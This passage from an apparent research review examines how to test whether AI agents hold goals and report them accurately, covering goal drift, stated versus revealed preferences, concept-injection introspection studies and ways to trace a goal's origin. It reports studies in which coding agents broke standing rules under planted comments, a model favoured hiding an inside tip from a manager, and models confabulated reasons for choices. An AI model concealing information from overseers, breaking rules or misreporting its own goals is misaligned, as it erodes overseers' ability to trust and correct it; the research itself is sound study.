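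These models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are out of date. The method is still useful, but it measures only how well a model pursues the goal in its prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that training may also have rewarded models for short outputs or for finishing promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block twenty times. A low score for one goal can therefore be a sign that the model is pursuing another. If the library agent neglected old computers whenever a release was due, it might be giving priority to deadlines, whatever its notes said.

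### The useless key

A theorem by MacDermott and colleagues helps to explain why it is hard to tell a subgoal from a final goal. If an agent's decisions can affect an outcome only through some intermediate step, its MEG towards that step is at least as high as its MEG towards the outcome. An agent that needs a key to reach its target will therefore score at least as high for getting the key as for reaching the target, even if the key is only a means. To find out whether the key is also a final goal, researchers have to break the connection between the key and the target.

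*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, the grid-world study, did this by removing the door. Its agent, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, saw the whole grid as text and moved one square at a time. The grids had sides of 7 to 15 squares and ranged from open floors to mazes. The agent's moves were optimal 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% of the time on the largest. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start with the target, made no significant difference, so the agent was evidently responding to the target's location and not just to a familiar layout.

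With the door in place, the agent collected the key and reached the target in all 100 runs. Without the door, it still reached the target in 98.9% of runs but picked up the useless key in 17%. Fewer than 3% of its moves were non-optimal, but 75% of those went towards the key. In a third layout, two routes were equally short and one of them contained a useless key. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, compared with about half for an agent with no preference. Its success rate was 71.4%, compared with 75.5% in matching grids without a key, but with 100 pairs of runs that difference could easily be chance.

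The key therefore attracted the agent but did not control its behaviour. The researchers, too, suspect that the attraction was a habit learned in training. An agent pursuing keys for their own sake would probably have collected far more than 17% of them in the second layout.

The researchers also used probes, which are small networks that learn to read information from a larger network's internal activity. From activity recorded before the model started reasoning, one probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. It placed the agent and the target within two squares of their true positions on average, even on the largest grids, but was poor at locating walls. After the model had reasoned, the first probe's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%. A second probe predicted the model's next move correctly 66.5% of the time after reasoning, up from 41.5% before, compared with 25% for guessing.

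These internal maps could explain some of the agent's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map the probe recovered. An agent that heads for the wrong square still has a goal, so checking its moves against the recovered map may be a better test than success alone. But in a mostly open grid, two of the four moves usually lead towards any given square, so a mistake will often be right by chance on a map that has the target in the wrong place.

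It is also unclear whether the agent used the maps, since a probe can read information that doesn't control behaviour. In preliminary experiments, the researchers replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a run in which the agent or target was somewhere else. This changed the model's moves only when they did it in every layer at once, at particular points in the text.

*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) found a pattern that fits better with goal pursuit. When models wrote code, the next subgoal was readable well before they started on it. The signal became less distinctive as they neared the end of that subgoal, which the researchers compare to a human intention fading once acted on. A signal for "old computers" that appeared before the library agent's relevant decisions and faded when the work was done would support the agent's declaration, especially if changing the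 signal also changed the agent's patches.

### Keeping a goal over a long task

A goal that controls behaviour also has to last. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied goal drift, in which an agent gradually departs from the goal it was given. Their agents managed a simulated investment fund under instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. The agents then received news stories and emails that argued for the other goal but never ordered them to switch. The researchers judged the agents by what they bought and sold, because models' reports about their own goals may be inaccurate. All four models drifted to some extent. When its prompt stated the goal forcefully, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to it almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

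Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured drift at each step as

GD = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M)/T

This drift score, which is different from the GD of Everitt and colleagues, is calculated from the money in investments that serve the goal, the money in investments that serve the rival goal, and the total budget. An agent with 80% of its budget in the right investments and 20% in the wrong ones has a drift of 0.2. Apart from GPT-4o-mini, an older model included for comparison, the models showed practically no drift over 30 steps.

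The models did much worse when they took over from an agent that had already drifted from its goal. Menon and colleagues gave each model the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had given in to the pressure, then let it continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually named the right goal but had trouble pursuing it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently pursued the right goal. The effect was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where most models recovered.

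In a related experiment, some models correctly stated that a temporary goal had ended and put all their new money into the right investments, but they didn't sell the old ones. Their declared goal controlled new decisions but didn't lead them to reverse earlier ones. The library agent might likewise make every new patch work on old computers but never repair the older code that crashes on them.

Menon and colleagues also had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the system prompt so that the goal was to reduce emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. We would expect this persistence from an agent with a goal of its own, but it could also be habit, since a model that picks up drift from another agent's record can surely pick up a habit from its own. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned before acting, it switched to the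 new goal, so the standard version's persistence was probably not a settled commitment.

A feedback loop repeatedly feeds an agent's past actions back to it, and that record can keep a pattern going whether or not the agent has formed a goal. This is a serious problem when testing whether a declared goal controls behaviour.

More recent agents seem to keep to a task well. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) had agents build browser games in runs of around a thousand model calls, during which the program shortened the agent's context several times. Agents stayed on the requested game 96% to 100% of the time over full runs. On large tasks, gpt-6.1-sol's adherence to its original plan fell from 100% to 91.4% in the last quarter, but its adherence to the goal stayed at 100%. Nearly all of the unplanned work still served the game, so counting every departure from the plan as drift would have penalised the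 agent for adapting. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), the field still has no general criterion for distinguishing drift from adaptation, and the proposed measures are early and not standardised.

### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish stated preferences, what people say they would choose, from revealed preferences, what they actually choose. The best-known attempt to measure a language model's preferences, *Utility Engineering* (2025), falls somewhere between the two. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models which of two described outcomes they preferred, over many pairs, and fitted utilities to the answers. They reported that larger models' answers fitted a single ranking better, and took this as evidence that models develop value systems as they get larger.

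The main objection to a forced choice is that it produces an answer even when the model has no preference. A model that always picks the first option will seem to want whatever the researchers list first, and a change of wording may reverse other answers. One reply is to ask in both orders and average the results, as Mazeika and colleagues did. That model then averages 50% for each outcome, which correctly suggests indifference. Researchers can also average over different wordings. However, a model that chose an outcome 90% of the time under one wording and 10% under another would also average 50%, although it isn't indifferent under either. Researchers therefore need to report the results for each wording alongside the average. Even perfectly consistent answers would be about imaginary outcomes, and the model gives up nothing by choosing one.

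Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, came closer to revealed preferences by observing coding agents' behaviour. Each agent handled 12 requests under a standing rule that favoured one value over another. For example, one rule required it to write passwords into the code for convenience, and the opposite rule prohibited this for security. In some runs, the code included comments with arguments against the rule. The researchers tested both rules with and without the comments, so if agents preferred one value, they would break the rule favouring the other value more often.

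GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 broke the convenience rule increasingly often when comments contained arguments for security, but they seldom broke the security rule when comments contained arguments for convenience. With comments opposing a rule that put speed ahead of security, GPT-5 mini was breaking the rule in every run by the ninth request. Unlike the other two, Grok Code Fast 1 gave up privacy when comments contained arguments that the data was useful.

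No instruction in these runs told the agents to put security above the rule, so their choices revealed a priority that wasn't in the prompt. But some of the comments claimed to come from security reviewers or legal departments, so an agent that gave way to them may have been deferring to apparent authority. A warning about a security hole is also more believable than one about inconvenience. Comments with equal authority and plausibility on both sides would give a clearer result. Saebo and colleagues also note that they tested only three pairs of values, all related to safety, in small codebases.

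### A cost ladder for a self-declared goal

Most published tests of goal pursuit use goals that researchers assigned. In the exceptions, the agent rarely has to give anything up to pursue its goal. The agents in Szeider's runs chose their own projects, but they had nothing else to do, and Sophia's agent generated its 13 tasks while its user was idle. One test would make the agent give up more at each step to keep pursuing a goal it declared itself, and record when it stops. The following protocol is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented.

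The researchers make many copies of the library agent, each with the same memories and the same note about old computers. They also give each copy a second note, in the same form, with a control goal drawn at random from a list of similar jobs. One such note might read, "I want this library's error messages to be available in more languages." Each copy then chooses once between fixing an ordinary bug, for 100 points on the developer's score, and writing a patch that serves one of the two goals, for 100 points minus a penalty. The researchers randomize the order and wording of the options.

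The table shows how often copies might choose the patch over the ordinary bug, with each percentage based on 100 copies. The first figure in each pair is for the declared goal and the second is for the control goal.

| Points given up (invented) | Declared goal has special force | Agent follows any such note | Declaration is only talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% / 60% | 90% / 88% | 52% / 50% |
| 10 | 85% / 30% | 82% / 80% | 12% / 14% |
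| 20 | 76% / 12% | 70% / 71% | 5% / 4% |
| 40 | 55% / 4% | 41% / 43% | 1% / 2% |

The first pattern would count in favour of the declaration, because the agent gives up much more for the goal it declared than for one the researchers chose at random. In the second, the note controls behaviour, but any other note would have done the same, so the agent is treating its declaration as an instruction. The third pattern counts against the declaration. With 100 copies per figure, sampling error is up to about 10 percentage points either way. The researchers should decide beforehand what counts as success. They might require at least 60% for the declared goal when the agent must give up 20 points for it, and a lead of at least 30 percentage points over the control.

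The ladder works only if points affect the agent's choices. To check, the researchers would offer some copies two ordinary bugs, one worth 100 points and one worth 80. If these copies often chose the 80-point bug, a 20-point difference would have little effect on their choices, and the high figures in the first column would be weak evidence that the declared goal controls behaviour.

The agent's memories are a bigger difficulty. After months of work, they probably mention old computers far more often than translated error messages, so the agent could produce the first pattern just by imitating them. A test similar to the useless key could check for this. Some of the patches on offer would look like the agent's usual work on old computers, but a clearly visible test result would show that they make the library crash on those machines. An agent that was copying its past behaviour would often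 accept these patches, while one that wanted old computers to work would reject them and might give up points to write a patch that worked.

The researchers would then take away the agent's usual test machine and see whether it found another way to test. Finally, they would tell it that an independent check had found the library working on every old computer. If the agent had the goal it declared, the rate at which it chose further patches for old computers should fall to about the rate for the control goal. If it kept giving up 40 points for patches that no longer helped any computer, its real goal might be to write such patches, or it might be acting out of habit, with no goal here.

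## Testing whether a model's account of its goals is accurate

If the library agent failed those tests, its note about old computers would be wrong, but a reflective loop would keep using it. Loops that revise goals usually work from a description of them, such as Sophia's self-model. Suppose the agent chooses whichever patch gets the library's software tests to pass soonest, but writes in its notes that it chose the patch to support old computers. At its monthly reflection, it might decide that few people still own old computers and switch to supporting new phones. The notes would record a thoughtful change of purpose, but the agent would keep picking quick patches, and nobody would have examined that tendency.

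An account of a goal is accurate if it matches what the agent does. An agent that correctly writes that it favours short patches may have learned this from its own log, as anyone else with the log could have. Or it may have produced plausible narration, an account put together from what such agents usually say, which will sometimes be right. The agent has privileged access only if it can report something about itself that an outside observer with the same text could not. Liu's interviews couldn't have shown privileged access, since the profiles were in the prompt.

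Researchers disagree about when a model's report counts as introspection. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comsa and Shanahan propose a "lightweight" definition, under which the report need only be accurate and be caused in part by the internal state it describes. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) also requires the model to do better than an outsider could with the same computation or less. In its experiments, models wrote a sentence and judged their own sampling temperature, then other models judged the temperature from the prompt and the sentence. A model that reads its own wild sentence and answers "high" may satisfy the lightweight definition, but it has no privileged access if another model can judge the temperature just as well from the same text.

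The lightweight standard may be enough for a loop that changes only text, because the agent could correct its account by reading its log carefully. But an aim that training put into the weights may have left no record in a log.

### Predicting its own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested privileged access by comparing how well a model predicted its own behavior with how well a second model predicted it. For example, they asked the model what the second character of its output would be if it were given the prompt "Near the summits of Mount". If it would have written "Fuji", the right answer was "u". They also asked whether it would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and the researchers checked its answers by running the original prompts separately.

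Without training, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Binder and colleagues therefore trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. On new kinds of prompt, Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better (49.4%) than Llama predicted it (36.6%). More examples didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000.

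In a second experiment, the researchers changed the model's behaviour to see whether its predictions would change too. They took a GPT-4o model that had already learned to predict its own behaviour and trained it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to ordinary prompts, none of which asked the model about itself. Its behaviour changed on other prompts too, and its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If the model had been reciting a stored description of itself, its predictions should have kept matching the old behaviour.

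The advantage may simply come from similarity, though. According to Lindsey, whose experiments come later in this section, Song and colleagues found that models are better at predicting models that resemble them more, and that a model's advantage in predicting itself is no larger than this would lead us to expect. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) tested 21 open models on subjects that included grammar, without training them to predict themselves, and found that they failed to introspect. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reported that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies without special training, but that success on one task or model didn't readily transfer to others.

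Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates its answer internally and then works out the property it was asked about. That would explain why it failed with longer answers. When asked about the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story, models did no better than guessing the most common answer. They also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether they would give in to a user's doubts. Llama trained on its own behaviour was right 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o trained on Llama's behaviour was right 76.5% of the time. A goal affects behaviour over hundreds of steps and often under pressure, so these failures are more relevant to the library agent than the success in predicting the second character of an answer.

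### Describing learned preferences and aims

A few studies come closer to testing accounts of goals by training a tendency into a model and then asking the model about it. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples that showed a behaviour, such as choosing risky lotteries, but never described it. Models trained on the risky choices could then describe themselves as risk-seeking.

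Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments on open models. The one that most closely involves a goal is a game called Make Me Say, in which the model tries to get a person to say a target word without saying it first or letting the person guess what it is doing. After training the model, the researchers asked it questions such as which word it wanted the user to say. Some questions asked only for a dictionary definition of the word or a film title containing it. The table shows the share of answers they classed as self-aware.

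| Trained tendency | Small change to one layer | Larger change to all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Making risky choices | 100% | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | 85% | 82% |
| Getting the user to say "ring" | 66% | 72% |
| Getting the user to say "spring" | 56% | 68% |

The small change adds a product of two learned vectors to one layer's weights W, so that for an input x the layer computes

h = Wx + α(a·x)b

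Since a·x is a single number, the training can only move the layer's output back or forth along one direction, b. Bozoukov and colleagues found that adding one fixed vector to the model's activations (the numbers its layers compute) worked about as well as the training.

That makes the self-descriptions easier to explain without introspection. If training pushes the model towards "risk", the same push could make it choose the riskier lottery and also answer "risk" when asked whether it prefers risk or safety. The model would then describe itself correctly without introspecting. Lindsey, however, treats similar results as partly introspective. The answers to the questions about films and dictionary definitions are harder to explain as a push towards one word, but the paper gives no scores for the models before training, so we can't tell how much the training added.

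*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, 2025) used preferences that were harder to guess. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were fine-tuned to make choices using randomly chosen weights for each option's attributes. For example, a model might learn to give a flat's light three times as much weight as its size. The models could then report these weights fairly accurately without seeing their own choices. Further training on such reports made them more accurate, including for choices that fine-tuning had not taught. Because the weights were random, a model couldn't get them right by describing what people usually want. This is the best evidence here that a model can describe its own preferences. However, the model might be recalling a fact about itself that it stored during training, and that fact could go out of date when the preference changes.

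*Spilling the Beans* (2025) tested models' reports of hidden objectives, but the system prompt always included the objective and an instruction to keep it secret. The results can therefore show whether a model will disclose an aim it has read about, but not whether it could discover one it hasn't been told about.

### Injecting a concept

Another approach is to change the model's internal state directly and see whether its report changes. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models, in a study that first appeared in 2025. To obtain a vector for "dust", he recorded the activations just before the model's reply to "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words:

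v(dust) = h(dust) − average of h(other words)

He then told the model that a researcher might inject a thought into its mind, asked whether it noticed one, and added the vector to its activations as it answered:

h ← h + s·v(dust)

If the injection strength s is too low, the model doesn't detect the injected concept, and if it is too high, the model may describe specks of dust as if it could see them. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, identified the concept, and reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept. Without the ordering requirement, the model could have inferred the injection from what it had already written about dust.

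Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, roughly two thirds of the way through the network. With no injection, the Claude models in public use raised no false alarms in 100 trials. Lindsey also checked whether the vectors simply made the model say yes, and found that Opus 4.1 didn't say yes more often to unrelated questions it would normally answer with no.

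The model detected only 20% of injections, even after reading an explanation of the experiment. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the rate of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 answers seemed to refer to the concept. He also warns that even when the model correctly detects an injection, it may invent the rest of its answer. For example, Opus 4.1 compared one injection to somebody turning on a light in a dark room full of tools, but nothing in the experiment supports those details.

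The experiment closest to a test of goals concerns a much smaller intention, the intention to say a particular word. Lindsey asked a model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but filled in its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. If he had injected the vector for "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, it was more likely to say that it had meant it, and it made up a reason. Injecting the vector for a different word, or injecting the one for "bread" only after the answer, didn't have this effect. The model was evidently checking its earlier internal state, which is some evidence that it has access to that state. But it also accepted a planted intention as its own, so asking an agent which of its goals are its own may be unreliable.

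### Noticing that something is unusual

Other researchers have reproduced the detection result in open models, and the debate is now mostly about how to interpret it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that models could detect an injection even when they couldn't reliably identify the concept. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple".

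*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) measures detection and identification separately. It counts a model as aware only if the model reports injections more often on trials that have one than on trials that don't. The model detected 242 of the 500 injected concepts at least 32% of the time. The concepts' vectors predicted 44.4% of the variation in detection rates, so some kinds of internal change are much easier to detect than others.

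In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that the model may only be noticing that something is odd. They added a third condition, in which they left the activations unchanged and used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B both reproduced Lindsey's pattern when they could answer only "injection" or "nothing", but they also often classed the obsession prompts as injections. When the researchers offered "manipulated text" as a third answer, Llama did little better than chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

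Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. A simple classifier that saw only the input words, before the network had processed them, predicted the labels as well as the models did or better, so the supposedly internal information was available in the text.

Some critics hold that introspection must involve a second-order process, one that represents the model's own states as states. A smoke alarm responds to smoke without representing anything about itself, and a model could respond to unusual activations in much the same way. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that noticing an internal change is introspective access if the report depends on the change, doesn't go through the model's own output, and isn't just the change translated into words. The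 disagreement may be partly about what "introspection" means. The practical problem is that a report that "something is odd" gives a reflective loop very little information about the agent's goals.

Some results show that models can detect more than the presence of an injection. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked models which injection was stronger. Models could tell only when the injections were in early layers, and they did better when the difference in strength was larger. However, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that injection can also shift models towards answering yes, so other models still need the control that Opus 4.1 passed.

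A model's account of itself also depends on what it has read. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model reported the injections 0.3% of the time by default and 39.9% after it had read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. Its answers also gave more information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected, up from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, compared with about 3.17 for perfect identification of nine equally common concepts. The signal was present inside the model even when it denied noticing anything. So if the library agent denies having a goal, that isn't strong evidence that it has none.

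### Which internal states reach a report

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Claude models from July 2026, looks for the internal states that a model could put into words. Its main tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in a middle layer would affect what the model writes, now or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. For activations h in a given layer, it computes

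lens(h) = softmax(W·norm(Jh))

J is the average effect of that layer on the last one, W turns the last layer's activations into a score for every word or word fragment, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words the state tends to make the model write. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 silently picked a sport, "soccer" was high on the list before the model named it. After the researchers replaced the "soccer" vector with the "rugby" vector, the model named rugby.

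These vectors accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation in the model's representation of a concept, yet they controlled most of its reports. When the researchers swapped only that part of the representation in similar tests, the replacement became one of the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped everything else.

The same study found that a model can act on one piece of information and report another. While the model read a Spanish passage, the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in this reportable part. When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish.

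However, a model's reports are sometimes connected to its behaviour. In a simple choice game, the lens showed "repeat" or "switch" before the model chose, and swapping the two reversed its choice. When the model had to infer an unstated fact to answer a question, replacing that fact with another changed the answer to match in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5. This suggests that an agent's account is more likely to be right about decisions it worked through than about its habits. The library agent might accurately report why it postponed a release but be unable to report its habit of approving short patches.

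The lens can also reveal aims that a model hasn't mentioned. It showed the words "secretly" and "trick" in a model that training had made prone to writing malicious code. The researchers also trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and mostly reverted when they removed the representations this training had added. Training a model to reflect can therefore change how it behaves, and a loop that trained a model on its own reflections might do the same, although here the researchers chose the principles.

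### Playing a character

In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued instead that a chatbot is best understood as playing a character, and that its first-person statements are what the character would say. In a game of twenty questions, a person picks an object at the start and answers questions about it, but a model may answer without having picked one. If the user asks for the final answer again, the model may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers.

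A goal could be like that object. If asked why it chose ten patches, the library agent might say it wanted to support old computers, and if asked again, that it wanted to keep memory use low, because both goals fit the text. Under the role-play account, answers should vary in this way whenever several goals fit the text, and a different model playing the same character should give similar answers. Editing the character should also change the reported goal, even if the agent's choices stay the same. If the agent is introspecting, its report should change when its internal state changes, even if the text is identical.

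Lindsey's detection results are hard to explain as role play alone, because a model following a script about injected thoughts should also have claimed to notice them when there were none. Role play is a much better explanation for the details models added to their successful answers. A model could also be playing a character and still describe its goals accurately, since the character might be what has the goals. Bozoukov and colleagues suggest that their models may be adopting "self-aware personas" suited to each context. If so, a model trained on risky lotteries should also claim other traits associated with gamblers, whether or not its choices show them. A model that was examining its own tendencies would not be expected to claim traits that its choices don't show.

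The Jacobian lens gives some support to a more complicated version of the role-play account. After post-training, while the model was still reading the user's message, its reportable states included reactions typical of the Assistant, the character Claude normally plays. When the model played somebody else, the word "fictional" appeared. The model's usual character may therefore differ internally from one it takes on temporarily, but that doesn't make the usual character's account of its goals accurate.

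Models' reports of experience can depend heavily on the prompt. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), by Cameron Berg and colleagues, found that GPT, Claude and Gemini models reliably described having experiences when instructed to attend to their own cognitive activity. The models almost always denied having experiences under comparable prompts, including ones that introduced ideas about consciousness. Models from different companies also gave similar descriptions. The researchers don't regard this as direct evidence of consciousness, but they think it deserves investigation.

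A sceptic could argue that an instruction to attend to one's own attention reads like the start of a meditation, and that models trained on much the same human writing would continue it in similar ways. Against this, Berg and colleagues found that suppressing internal features associated with deception and role play in an open model made claims of experience more common, whereas a simple role-play account predicts fewer. But suppressing those features might also weaken a trained habit of denying experience, in which case the increase would tell us little about whether the claims were true. The less controversial lesson for goals is that a loop that keeps telling a model to examine itself may be producing the self-descriptions it records, much as Szeider's prompt may have encouraged agents to write about their own nature.

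### From injected concepts to goals

Lindsey leaves preferences and behavioural tendencies to future work, and these may well be harder for a model to report than an injected concept such as "dust". The model may detect an injected concept because it is out of place. A goal that has guided the library agent for months fits the rest of its context, so a mechanism that detects anomalies would probably miss it.

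A goal also has more structure than a concept. The concept of old computers could be active because the agent wants to support them, wants to drop them, or has just read a complaint about them. The agent could therefore name the topic correctly without identifying its goal. Plunkett's experiment avoids this problem by having the model report how strongly it weighs each attribute, but the model's preferences governed single choices and came from training that researchers had designed.

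### Changing the aim without telling the agent

Binder and colleagues' second experiment can be adapted to goals. Researchers would make copies of the library agent and train each one on patch choices that favour one of eight aims, such as low memory use or fast start-up. The training examples would contain no reasons or statements about goals. All the copies would keep the same earlier notes, which name support for old computers as the goal. The researchers would first use trade-offs and changed circumstances, like those in the last section, to confirm that the new aim controls the choices. They would then ask each copy, in several wordings, what it is trying to achieve, and have it predict its choice between patches it hasn't seen.

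An observer, ideally a similar model without the training, would get the notes and all the training examples and answer the same questions about the copy. With eight aims, guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The possible results are:

| The copy names | The observer names | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The new aim | Something else | The copy has some privileged access |
| The new aim | The new aim | The copy is accurate, but the examples gave the aim away |
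| Old computers | Either | The copy is repeating its notes |
| A different aim each time | Either | The copy is making up a plausible answer |

The second result is likely, because examples that teach an aim clearly will also reveal it to a careful reader. The researchers could therefore ask both the copy and the observer to predict side effects of the training. For example, a copy trained to save memory when repairing date functions might also start deleting tests, which the examples never showed. If the copy could predict this and the observer couldn't, the prediction would rest on information that wasn't in the examples. If the copies also reported a new aim when training had changed nothing, the researchers would have to subtract those false alarms.

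Finally, the researchers would give half the copies a new note that confidently describes the wrong aim, then question all the copies again. An agent in a reflective loop regularly reads notes like this. If one false sentence changes its answer but not its patches, that answer is not a reliable way to identify the goal being revised in the loop.

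## Tracing where a goal came from

Suppose the library agent passes the tests in the last two sections. It gives up points to keep the library working on old computers, and it reports this goal accurately. We still wouldn't know where the goal came from. The operator might have mentioned a school full of old laptops in January, or training might have given the model a preference for lightweight software, in which case any copy of the model would share it.

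Asking the agent where its goal came from probably won't help, because models readily explain choices they had no earlier reason to make. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) told two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to secretly choose one of ten numbered options. Every run contained the same text up to that point, so the model was in the same state each time and no run could hold its own choice. When Shkolnikov later asked for the choice, the answers ranged over all ten options. If the prompt had named an option as the secret choice, that option received about 99.9% of the answer probability. Once a randomly sampled answer was in the record, later answers followed it in about 99% of cases, and the model's explanations for the choice followed it too.

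The experiment also implies that two copies of the library agent with the same weights and text can't have different goals until something makes their texts differ.

### Removing one source at a time

Researchers can instead test what caused a goal. They would save the June version of the agent and measure how often copies of it give up 20 points for a patch that helps old computers. Then they would change one possible source of the goal, keep everything else the same, and measure again.

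| Source | Change | What it suggests if the goal disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Reword it, or remove lines that could suggest the goal | The current instructions support the goal |
| Memory | Swap in the memories of a copy that served different users | Something in the records supports it |
| Operator | Rerun the months since January with neutral messages in place of the operator's | The operator's messages helped to start it |
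| Model | Swap in a model of similar ability with different training | Something in the original weights supports it |

The changed copies must still be able to pursue the goal. A weaker model might not notice that a patch crashes on an old computer, and the swap would then seem to have removed the goal. So the researchers should check that every version can repair ordinary bugs and predict which patches will run on old computers.

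We would learn little about where the goal came from by deleting the operator's old messages in June, because the agent may have copied their content into its notes months earlier. Memory preserved the edited style in a similar way in *Layered Mutability*. Removing something now can show whether it sustains a goal, but researchers have to rerun the history without it to find out whether it started the goal.

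Removing a line that names a goal from the prompt can also change an agent's behaviour when the agent wasn't pursuing that goal. In another experiment, Shkolnikov cast the models as a trading system that had bought shares after an inside tip, then measured how strongly they favoured hiding the tip from a manager. Adding the objective "maximise quarterly returns" increased Gemma's preference for concealment by 12 percentage points when concealment protected the gains. If Gemma had been pursuing returns, the objective should have reduced this preference when concealment meant losing the gains, but it still increased it by 3 points. For Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4 points. Shkolnikov calls the comparison exploratory because the models did poorly on checks of whether they had understood the payoffs. Still, a sentence that names a goal may influence an agent without giving it that goal, perhaps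 by evoking a certain kind of trader. Researchers should therefore also check that the agent's choices make sense for the goal, for example by offering it patches that look helpful but crash on old computers.

Changing one source at a time gives misleading results when two sources support the same goal. If the operator's message and the agent's note are each enough to support the goal, removing either one changes nothing, so both look irrelevant. If the goal needs both, removing either one eliminates the goal, so each looks like the whole cause.

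### A worked example

When the sources of a goal overlap, researchers can test every combination of them. In this example, they vary the prompt, the memories and the model. All the numbers are invented. The original prompt asks the agent to maintain the library "for everyone who uses it", and the plain prompt leaves those words out. The replacement memories come from a copy that spent the same months with different users. Each figure is the share of 100 copies that give up 20 points for old computers.

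| Prompt | Memories | Original model | Other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Its own | 76% | 70% |
| Original | Replacement | 14% | 12% |
| Plain | Its own | 64% | 60% |
| Plain | Replacement | 10% | 10% |

The effect of a source is the average of the four figures with the original version minus the average of the four with the substitute:

- memories: 67.5 − 11.5 = 56 percentage points
- prompt: 43 − 36 = 7 percentage points
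- model: 41 − 38 = 3 percentage points

Sampling error on each difference is about 5.5 points either way. The memories clearly support this goal, the prompt may help a little, and the effect of the model could be chance. In Szeider's runs, guessing each model's usual pattern was correct for 14 of 18 runs, so an agent like those would probably show a much larger effect of the model.

The researchers should publish the result for each combination of prompt and memories, because averages can hide an effect that requires both. Suppose 76% of the copies with both the original prompt and their own memories had the goal, compared with 10% of the copies in each of the other groups. The prompt and the memories would then each have an average effect of 33 percentage points, even though neither has any effect without the other.

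Training could have contributed a great deal to the goal in both models, even though the choice of model had only a small effect. Both learned from much the same human writing, and the 3 points reflect only the differences between them. The 100 copies with the same memories also represent only one history, so the researchers would have to repeat the test with replacement memories from several other agents.

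### A goal from the agent's own history

Even with an effect of 56 points, the goal could have come from a user, the operator or the agent, because the memories include users' requests and the operator's text as well as the agent's actions. If a user asked the agent never to drop support for old machines and the agent complied, the goal came from the user through the memory.

To find out whether the agent's own conduct mattered, researchers could rerun it from January and control one of its actions. Suppose two bug reports arrive on the first morning, one from the owner of an old laptop and one from the owner of a new phone, and copies of the agent are about equally likely to start with either. The researchers toss a coin for each copy to decide which bug it repairs first. They then run the copies in a simulated world where satisfied users come back and bring others, so the first repair influences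 who writes in later.

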